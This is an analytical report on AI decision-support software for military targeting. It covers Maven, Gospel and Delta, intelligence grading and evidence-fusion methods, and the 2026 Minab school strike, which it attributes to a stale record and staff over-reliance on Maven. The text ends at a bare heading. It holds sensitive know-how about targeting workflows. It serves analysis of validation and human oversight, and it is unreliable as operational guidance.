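# Target identification and ranking with AI under uncertain intelligence: how to validate, trust and oversee it

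## What targeting software does and what has to be judged

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack, putting the choices in order and matching a weapon or some other response to each. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. A radar can be a target, and so can a warehouse if the adversary keeps missiles in it. Much of the difficulty in targeting comes from having to judge a potential target's function, which a camera rarely shows directly.

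Over the past decade, several armed forces have brought software into this process. The software collects sensor data and intelligence reports, labels what they appear to show, proposes possible targets and, in some systems, ranks them. Such a program is a decision-support system, meaning that it makes recommendations and a person decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of AI-enabled decision-support systems. They take in many kinds of data, generate information for a particular user, let users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share their knowledge base, and exchange data directly with older military systems. Generating information most resembles "AI" in the popular sense, but the other functions matter for reliability too. For example, a wrong entry that one headquarters adds to the shared knowledge base reaches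 all the others.

### One site from detection to assessment

Harrow Yard is a walled compound with one long shed outside a town. The compound, the town and all the numbers given here for the compound are invented.

In the collection step, a satellite photographs the yard twice a day because someone asked for coverage of the road beside it, and a receiver picks up radio traffic in the area. In the detection step, a program compares new pictures with old ones and marks six long vehicles that were absent last week. A classifier, a program that assigns a label and usually a score, then labels them "missile transporter, 0.82". The score reflects how well the picture matches patterns from the classifier's training. Only a test against known cases can show whether 82 of every 100 such labels are right.

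Fusion combines several sources into one assessment. Here the software links the label to radio traffic from two kilometres away and to a three-year-old database entry that lists the yard as a military depot. The combined confidence rises to 0.90. Whether this increase is justified depends on facts the number does not show, such as whether the entry is still accurate and whether the radio traffic is related to the yard.

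An analyst now drafts a nomination, a proposal that the force consider the yard for attack. Intelligence staff then vet the nomination by checking whether the evidence supports the description. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) leaves vetting to the member nations, so two nominations on the same coalition list may have passed checks of different strictness. Planners then rank the yard against everything else on the list, according to the commander's priorities. Lawyers also review it. In a reservation to the NATO text, the United States says that its own intelligence, operations and legal staff all review a target for compliance with the law of war. A commander or the commander's delegate approves or refuses.

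By this point Harrow Yard may be one line on a screen, with a name, a type, a confidence level and a rank. Finding out how old the database entry is probably takes a few more clicks.

After a strike, analysts assess the result. Pictures show that the shed burned, but they may not show whether it held missiles, and they do not show whether losing those missiles will weaken the enemy. If analysts assess only the physical damage, nobody learns whether the nomination was right, and any mistake in it can be repeated.

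The Joint Chiefs' doctrine groups this work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to combat assessment, and allows staff to work on several at once. The steps above can therefore overlap in practice. For example, a lawyer may be reading a file while analysts are still changing it.

### Three questions inside one score

A single line on the screen can combine three questions: what the object is, whether the law allows an attack on it, and how much its loss would matter. In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practise the corresponding tasks separately. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), they identify and locate potential targets, then filter them down to the lawful ones, then prioritise those that remain.

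A target's identity is a matter of fact. If a classifier reports that missile transporters stood in a yard on Tuesday, someone can in principle find out whether they did and mark the classifier right or wrong. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the target's identity, but also on how the enemy uses the place, which civilians are near it and what advantage the attacker expects, and a vehicle label doesn't settle those points.

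A target's importance depends on the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* holds that a potential target matters only to the extent that it enables enemy capabilities that the force must affect to reach the commander's objectives. If the objectives change, so does the importance of Harrow Yard, even if the yard itself stays the same. Importance also depends on how the enemy responds. A depot that the enemy can replace in two days has little strategic importance, even if it was full.

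Suppose a program scores each site by multiplying confidence by importance, which is rated from 0 to 100. Harrow Yard has a confidence of 0.90 and an importance of 40, so it scores 36. A second invented site, Mill Basin, has a confidence of 0.45 and an importance of 80, so it also scores 36. The program ranks the two sites equally, even though Mill Basin is more likely than not to be mislabeled. A reviewer ought to see that high importance has made up for weak identification, and may well want to reject that trade-off. The score also doesn't reflect whether families live next door.

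### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

In deliberate targeting, staff work from lists of known targets and either schedule an attack or hold forces on call for one. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which turn up or become urgent during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The difference is whether there is enough time to put the target into a plan. The Air Force annex calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles.

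The doctrinal planning cycle for US air power runs for 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say a strike comes three or four days after headquarters guidance even when everything works. About 24 of the 72 hours go to developing, nominating and ranking targets. Staff have done most of that coordination in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands end up with different versions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that these version errors risk harm to civilians or friendly forces.

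In deliberate targeting, the hardest tasks for the software are therefore record-keeping and ranking. It has to keep hundreds of files current and consistent, and it typically fails when a file that was once correct is now out of date. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), press accounts of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describe outdated intelligence of this sort. In dynamic targeting, the hardest tasks are detection, labelling and fusion, because there may be only one pass of one sensor and a few minutes to examine the data. A system could do well at one kind of targeting and badly at the other, so test results from deliberate targeting are weak evidence of how it will perform in dynamic targeting.

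An awkward case falls in between, when a commander decides that several dozen targets planned for next week must be hit tomorrow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the slowness of such reshuffling frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they see faster software as a remedy. It probably is one for operations, but delay also gives staff a chance to look again. If software moves a target forward by a week, staff lose a week in which they might have noticed, for example, that a depot had closed.

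### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some air defences, such as Patriot and Aegis, have had modes close to this since the 1980s, which let them engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched the mode on. A decision-support system stops before engaging the target. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between supporting and controlling the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to destroying it.

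In the US Army's system, a person approves the target, and the software then sends the target data and firing orders to the artillery. This division of roles is clear on paper, but the value of the approval depends on what the person did before giving it.

Probasco reports that army leaders hope to reach one thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed, but she does not tie that goal to a number of staff. If 20 people split the work evenly, with one person on each decision, each decision would get 72 seconds. In that time a reviewer could read the line for Harrow Yard, but could hardly open the pictures, find the date of the depot entry and ask who uses the building across the road. A reviewer in that position approves the software's summary, and the real selection has happened before the reviewer sees it, even though the system still formally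 counts as decision support. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

The arithmetic is inconclusive because many dismissals are easy. Software also removes clerical work, such as retyping coordinates from one system into another, which would leave more time for each judgement if the number of targets stayed the same. Commanders decide how to use that time, and Feldstein complains that they mostly use it to generate more targets.

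### Maven, the Gospel and Delta

The American system has the fullest public record. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it grew into a targeting and battle-management system, with the data company Palantir reportedly its main technology contractor. The resulting software is the Maven Smart System. The version Probasco studied draws on commercial and military satellites, uses image recognition to highlight pictures for analysts, sends strike requests up the chain of command and stores damage assessments. The army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020. The trial did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting.

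Official statements indicate how widely US forces use Maven. A memorandum of March 9, 2026, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, makes it a program of record, an established programme with stable funding. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Having fewer systems is convenient for users, but it may also remove chances to notice that two systems disagree and ask why. Feldstein says that when one system does so much of the integration, a design flaw can cause outsized problems.

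Maven's part in the 2026 war against Iran took longer to establish. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools and said that humans would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop noted that he named no system, and the evidence for Maven's role then came from press reports. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on its performance. By September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was publicly crediting Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

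Much less is public about Israel's Gospel. The Israeli military has acknowledged a system of that name and said that it helps produce targets quickly. What is known about how it works comes mainly from journalists who spoke to Israeli intelligence personnel. These journalists describe software that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and a separate system, Lavender, that marks people.

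Ukraine's Delta is a different kind of system from the Gospel. The Ukrainian government openly presents it as a situational-awareness system, which puts reports from drones, satellites and observers onto a shared digital map. Commanders can choose targets from such a map without a program nominating them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who draw on journalists and researchers for both countries, nonetheless see a common core in software that gathers and sifts intelligence from many sources, usually for targeting decisions. A tester's main concern with Delta would be whether the map is accurate and current, while testing the Gospel would also mean examining how the program gets from data to a proposal.

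### What the speed figures measure

The best-known claim for Maven is that roughly 20 people can now do targeting work that took more than 2,000 in 2003. It comes from Probasco's interviews and her observation of one exercise. She found that the 18th Airborne Corps had shown that a team this small could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The corps did this in exercises, which range from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war. *Beyond Targeting* repeats the claim without mentioning the exercises. The saving in labour may well be real, but the comparison measured efficiency, and the smaller team could still be wrong as often as the larger one, or more often.

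The second claim concerns the opening of the Iran war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). That is about one every 86 seconds. This official count appears to cover only US strikes, since the briefing transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) mentions hundreds of Israeli targets separately. The link to AI began as press reporting, which Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes from *The Washington Post*.

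Caine also said that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning and hit hundreds of preplanned targets. The first-day figure therefore largely shows how fast a force can work through an existing list. It is weak evidence that software can find 1,000 new targets in a day, and it doesn't show whether the information on the list was still accurate that morning.

Stanley's later total averages about 340 targets a day. O'Connor, citing Axios's sources, reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still striking US forces in the region. Feldstein concludes that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, which bears on whether the targets were important. Judging whether they were correctly identified would require knowing how many of the 13,000 places matched the descriptions in their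 files, which Stanley's figure does not show.

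## Grading and combining uncertain intelligence

Intelligence staff had to judge whether separate pieces of evidence justified more confidence long before they had classifiers. The rise from 0.82 to 0.90 at Harrow Yard requires the same kind of judgement. Staff grade each report, express their judgements in agreed words and sometimes combine the reports by formula. A reviewer who sees only the final number can't tell how well they did any of this.

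### Four defects in a report

Suppose four reports come in about the shed at Harrow Yard. One informant says it held six missiles on Tuesday, a claim that is definite but uncertain, since it may be false. Another mentions "significant military activity", which is vague. Nobody has said how much activity is significant, so even someone who watched the yard all day might not know whether the report was true. A satellite passes over in thick cloud on Wednesday, so that day's record is incomplete. Monday's picture is sharp, but the six vehicles in it may be wooden dummies that the enemy put there to be photographed, in which case the picture is deceptive.

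An uncertain claim needs a probability, which later evidence can raise or lower. A probability for a vague claim means little until the informant clarifies the claim or an analyst chooses a definition. (The later discussion of ranking covers fuzzy sets, a mathematical treatment of vague terms.) A gap needs another look or, if that fails, a note saying that observation wasn't possible. With deception, more evidence of the same kind may not help, because the enemy may be supplying it, so analysts need a source that the enemy could not easily have fed false information. If the software gives all four reports a score of 0.7, the reviewer cannot tell which treatment each one needs.

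Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between risk, where past data can be used to estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where nobody reliably knows either the possible outcomes or their probabilities. He thinks uncertainty dominates military operations, because opponents hide, adapt and deceive. For example, past images of real transporters are a poor guide to what is in a yard that the enemy has arranged to deceive satellites.

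Incomplete information also makes a system's output hard to check. According to *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), when people cannot compare a model's analysis of the enemy with the facts, their trust in it depends almost entirely on how well it fits their own experience. That is a weak safeguard against deception, because a competent deceiver shows people what they expect to see.

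### Letters and numbers for sources

NATO intelligence staff grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information, a system that British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War. In NATO's 2003 wording, which Dragos posted to an online forum, A means a tried and trusted source, B a source that has been successful but leaves some doubt, E an unreliable source, and F a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 for information that other sources confirm, through 3 for "possibly true", to 5 for "improbable", while 6 means that nobody can judge whether the information is true. Staff give the two grades separately because any source, reliable or not, can be right or wrong in a particular report.

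Software can misuse these grades in at least two ways. It can treat F and 6, which mean "unknown", as the lowest grades. For example, a program that converts A to F into the numbers 6 to 1 would rank a new informant below one with a record of false reports. Software can also count the same agreement twice if it adds a confirming report as a separate item, because a grade of 1 already includes confirmation by another source. A tester can check for both faults with a handful of made-up reports.

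People don't keep the two grades separate very well either. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that one grade was influencing the other. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also separately gave a probability for each grade. In about a third of cases the two sets of answers conflicted or did not settle the order.

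Analysts' judgments also depend on how the question is worded. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts judged improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5) less likely to be accurate than confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1). When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 higher. A developer who converts B2 into, say, 0.75 is therefore making a choice that the graders might disagree with. The force should check how often B2 reports have turned out to be right.

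### Probability words and confidence

US intelligence analysts use a standard vocabulary for likelihood in finished assessments. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and usually known as Directive 203, sets out seven bands.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
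| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

NATO's probability bands differ from the American ones. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives NATO's range for "likely" as 60–90%. An analyst who thinks a judgement has an 85% chance of being right would write "likely" under the NATO scale and "very likely" under the American one. If coalition staff copy the word without the number into a file that uses the other scale, its meaning changes.

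The directive also separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write that Harrow Yard is likely to hold missiles, then add in a new sentence that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one intercept. Another site might also be "likely" to hold missiles, based on ten good sources. The next report could easily overturn the first judgement but probably not the second, and a score of 0.70 alone for both sites would hide this difference.

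Separating likelihood from confidence has worked less well in practice than in theory. NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019, criticises the directive for never defining the confidence levels. Most agencies used high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The paper also argues that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, because it is nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement. A program that displays the two as independent values should at least flag such combinations.

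Standard words help only if readers know what they stand for. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people, mostly Australians from the general public, eight statements from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report writers meant by words such as "likely". Some saw only the words, some could click through to the official table, some could hover over a word to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets beside it. With words alone, the participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap was 66% with brackets, but only 39% with the clickable table and 40% with the hover text. Just under half of the people with the table opened it.

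The 32% figure understates how well readers did. If someone took "likely" to mean 60–75%, which lies wholly inside the official 55–80%, the formula scored that answer at only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data without penalising such precision and got 51% for words alone and 82% for brackets. Brackets still did much better than the other formats, and readers still matched "unlikely" worst.

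Training doesn't remove the problem, at least in avalanche forecasting, where the event is usually rare. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less, possibly because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high to a forecaster. An analyst who searches thousands of ordinary buildings for a few command posts might come to use "likely" in the same way.

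If a force uses language models to summarise reports, the models also have to interpret the probability words in them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51 on average, against about 37 in earlier human studies. Most also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. The test used single words without context, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would interpret a whole report. It still suggests keeping the analyst's original number, where there is one, rather than having a model infer it from a word.

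Reports may often contain no such number. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the Directive 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, but a developer who plans to feed the seven bands into a fusion program should first count how many real reports use them.

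### What a second report is worth

In an invented example, analysts are assessing whether a building called Tollgate House is a command post. Before any report about it arrives, they put the probability at 5%, because about one in twenty comparable buildings has been one. An intercept operator then reports heavy radio traffic from the house. Suppose that operators make such reports about 40% of command posts and 5% of other buildings. The report is then eight times as likely if the house is a command post as if it is not. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio.

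Bayes' rule shows how far the report should change the estimate:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. Counts give the same result. Among 2,000 comparable buildings, 100 are command posts and 40 of those produce a report, while the other 1,900 produce 95 reports, so 40 of the 135 reports concern a command post. The evidence is strong, but the house is still more likely to be something else.

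If an independent second report of equal strength arrives, the odds become 64 to 19, or about 77%. But suppose the second report is a liaison officer's summary of the first, and another headquarters has logged it as new. Once the first report exists, the summary is equally likely whether or not the house is a command post, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 30%. Software that doesn't link the two reports will double count the first and show 77%, then 96% after one more copy. It would show the same figures if independent reports had corroborated the first.

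Often nobody knows whether two reports share an origin. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second report is a copy. Of the 40 true first reports, 4 would have copies and about 14 would have independent support. Of the 95 false ones, between 9 and 10 would have copies, and about 4 would have an independent second report that was also false. The probability for Tollgate House is then about 57%, down from 77% with no copying. With an even chance of copying, it falls to about 36%. Copying lowers the probability this much because a false report is easy to copy, while two independent false reports about one building are rare.

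Deception changes the likelihood ratio. If the enemy runs transmitters in ordinary buildings, so that 20% of them now produce a report, the ratio falls from eight to two. The first report would then raise the probability from 5% to only about 10%. A system that keeps using the old ratio of eight will be overconfident for as long as the deception works.

Ogîgău-Neamțiu describes software that does this updating with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another and on the hypothesis being assessed. In his example, more fuel deliveries, vehicle movements and troop concentrations raise the estimated probability of an offensive. But one large convoy could account for all three signs. The network can allow for this if its designers include that link, so a tester should ask to see the diagram and find out who chose its probabilities.

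### When evidence is missing or sources conflict

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and sometimes nobody has a good one. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some belief unassigned. Suppose the shed at Harrow Yard could be a missile store, a workshop or empty. A heat sensor shows that someone is using it, but not what for. The analyst can assign 0.6 to "store or workshop" as a pair, without splitting it between the two, and leave 0.4 unassigned.

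An intercept then supports "missile store" with 0.5, and the other 0.5 stays unassigned. Dempster's rule combines the sources by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other and assigning each product to what the two parts have in common. For example, "store or workshop" and "store" have "store" in common, so their product, 0.3, goes to "store". After all four multiplications, "store" has 0.5, "store or workshop" has 0.3, and 0.2 is still unassigned.

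The theory assigns two numbers to each possibility. Belief counts only the evidence that specifically supports it, and is 0.5 for the missile store. Plausibility counts all the evidence that doesn't contradict it, and is 1.0 here. A reviewer can see from the wide gap that much of the evidence is missing, which a single score of 0.75 would not show. However, the rule doesn't prevent double counting. If the software enters the intercept a second time as though it were new, belief in the missile store rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

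When two parts have nothing in common, such as "store" and "empty", Dempster's rule discards their product as conflict and scales up the remaining products until they add to 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised this step in 1984 with an example about two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. As *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) sets out, the conflicting products add up to 0.9999. The doctors agree only on the tumour, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and scaling turns that into 1, so the rule gives complete certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

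Defenders of the rule say the inputs are at fault. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) explains that the rule assumes fully reliable sources. The first doctor gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none, so if neither can be wrong, only the tumour is left. Multiplying the doctors' figures as ordinary probabilities and rescaling gives the same result, so switching to ordinary probability would not avoid the problem. *Zadeh Example*, an R Project document for statistical software, follows a reply by Haenni and gets odds of about 50 to 1 for meningitis or concussion against a tumour. *DSmT*, which promotes rival combination rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. That is fair, but modifying the inputs is a reasonable answer if they were at fault.

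An analyst can repair the calculation in several ways, such as discounting each source for possible error before combining them, or using a different rule that moves all conflict to the unassigned part. Applying these repairs to Zadeh's figures, with an invented discount of 10%, gives the following rounded results.

| Treatment | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
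| Dempster's rule, original figures | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each doctor allows 1% for the other's diagnosis | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Each doctor's opinion discounted by 10% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| All conflict moved to unassigned | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Discounting gives perhaps the most useful answer, because it leaves two serious candidates and shows that some doubt remains about both doctors. Moving all the conflict is cautious, but it discards the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* proposes possibility theory instead, which assesses each diagnosis against each doctor separately, so the tumour keeps the 0.01 that both doctors gave it.

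Another defence is to check the amount of conflict before accepting any result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts this but objects that no theory establishes beforehand when the rule can be trusted. That is true, but a tester can set a limit in practice by running cases with known answers, and any system should stop at a conflict of 0.9999. Zadeh's case is also an easy test to run. One invented sensor gives 99% to "missile store" and 1% to "bunker", and another gives 99% to "workshop" and 1% to "bunker". If the software shows a bunker at 1.00 with no warning, it isn't fit to combine conflicting sources.

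### What a fused assessment should carry

A combined score can hide all these problems, so it has to come with the evidence behind it. ODNI asks analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including possible deception and the age of the information. A fused assessment should do this for every item that changed the score, starting with where the item came from. For a database entry, that means naming the entry's original source rather than just writing "database". The same applies to commercial data and AI services, and a US intelligence standard described by ExecutiveGov now sets out how reports should cite them.

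Each item also needs an observation date, which may be much earlier than the date of the report or the file's last edit. How quickly a record goes out of date is a separate problem.

Dependence is harder to record because it concerns pairs of items. The practical method is to trace each item back to the person or sensor that made the original observation. If the depot entry for Harrow Yard came from an earlier intercept of the same radio network, the entry and the new radio traffic are not two independent reasons to suspect the yard. If nobody can trace an item, the software should label its origin "unknown" and show the score with and without that item.

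The assessment should also list what analysts looked for and did not find. Suppose that, after two independent reports, analysts estimate a 77% probability that Tollgate House is a command post. They would expect vehicles outside overnight at 80% of command posts and 20% of other buildings, but clear pictures show none. This absence is four times as likely if the house is not a command post, so the estimate falls to about 46%. If cloud had hidden the house, the estimate would have stayed at 77%. An empty "vehicles" field could mean either that analysts saw no vehicles or that they could not see the house.

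The search for explanations has to include mundane ones. Pfaff imagines soldiers whose model flags an oddly dispersed group of armoured vehicles. The soldiers suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable, and adjust the model to look for signs of either. A good record of that search would also show whether anyone looked for signs that the formation was routine.

For Harrow Yard, the entry behind the 0.90 might then list six long vehicles in one picture on Monday, with a classifier score of 0.82; radio traffic two kilometres away the same day, with no known link to the yard; a three-year-old depot entry of unknown origin; no guards or fuel trucks in two clear pictures; and cloud on Wednesday. A reviewer with 72 seconds could read that if it appeared beside the score.

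## Checking that the target record is still true

The depot entry for Harrow Yard, the invented compound, was three years old. It may have been accurate at first and become wrong when the soldiers moved out. An entry that was once right but no longer describes the site is a stale record. Source grades don't reveal stale records, because even a true report from a trusted source can go out of date. The best-documented recent case is the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

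### How a school stayed on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Local residents wrote online that the school occupied a former Guard building, according to The Insider's *What bastard builds a school inside a military base?* US intelligence was therefore probably right when it first classified the building as a Guard naval facility.

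The site then changed in ways that satellites could see. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the building and the base shared one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) reports that the building was already walled off in mid-2015. A Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, dates the finished walls and entrances to 2017. Building work in stages could explain the different dates. By 2018 there were bright murals on the outer walls and play markings on the ground.

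In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and the analyst's remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry. These details come from another Bloomberg story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

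In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours checking how proposed targets fit an operation's objectives. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that much of that work now took several minutes.

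Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds on a Saturday morning, while classes were in session. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the Guard compound were the only places struck within five kilometres over three days. That pattern suggests that the force aimed at each of them, so the mistake was probably in the description of the school building.

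Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg's September account gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Reuters cites an Iranian Red Crescent total of 175.

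### Human data, reliance on AI, or both

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike, but an initial US military inquiry had already found that American forces were likely responsible. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) recalls that Reuters first reported this finding on 5 March. An official told Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, that the strike was a "targeting error" and that the force had mistaken the school for part of the base. Another said that the coordinates were long out of date and came from a different defence agency.

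The first detailed explanation blamed the people who build target lists, not the software. It came in March from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Guard compound would have been on a list that staff had compiled over decades. By their account, analysts missed changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it.

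Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. That may be true of a program set up to look for such changes. But the site was in Maven, and there are no reports that the system flagged a problem.

In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry gave Bloomberg a broader explanation, describing a series of preventable failures that included the outdated record, the compressed planning, cuts to teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, and the officials did not know why they expected this.

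Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Its spokesperson also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

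These explanations are largely compatible. People created the stale record and failed to correct it, which supports the March account. If staff then skipped a check because they thought the software did it, reliance on the software also contributed, even if the software worked as Palantir had promised. Palantir has given its view of who had agreed to do the checking, but the system may still have been unsuitable for people who believed someone else had agreed to do it.

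We can't tell from the public evidence what would have happened without Maven. Staff working from spreadsheets would have started with the same wrong entry, and analysts had already missed the change during years of slower work. But a slower process might not have got through so many targets in time, and somebody might have looked at this one again.

A July CNN report, relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), complicates the September account. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts telling users to re-verify old records, and that commanders set them aside. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. If the report is right, at least some people knew the information was old. The staff who expected Maven to flag it may have been using a different screen, or the alerts may have stopped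 at a step before theirs, but the published accounts don't confirm either explanation.

### How good the evidence is

The physical facts have the best support, because anyone can check the satellite pictures, the school's archived website and the video of the attack. The video shows a missile hitting a nearby building. Reuters showed it to five munitions experts, and four thought the missile was probably a Tomahawk.

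Almost everything reported about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed sources, including the 2019 remark, the disregarded alerts, the recommendation through Maven and the over-reliance on it. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg or CNN and, like the copied report about Tollgate House, add no independent support. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen people, but most described procedures or background, and only some had direct knowledge of the inquiry.

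Even the secondhand details need care. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that it did not show the school. But a picture from early 2019 should show the school's finished walls and probably its murals. The picture may have been older or too coarse, or an analyst may have mistaken the school for a naval facility. A new picture would help if the old one lacked detail, but an analyst who didn't recognise a school in the old picture might not recognise it in a new one either.

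The inquiry's report could resolve some of this. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted the findings in April. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon still said in mid-October that the investigation was continuing, while unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon calls the work incomplete.

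The delay also affects other targets. CNN's sources said that, as of early July, commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One source said that the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Central Command had also given only a few officers access to the interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them, since their target lists might have included records with the same defect.

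### MIDB and MARS

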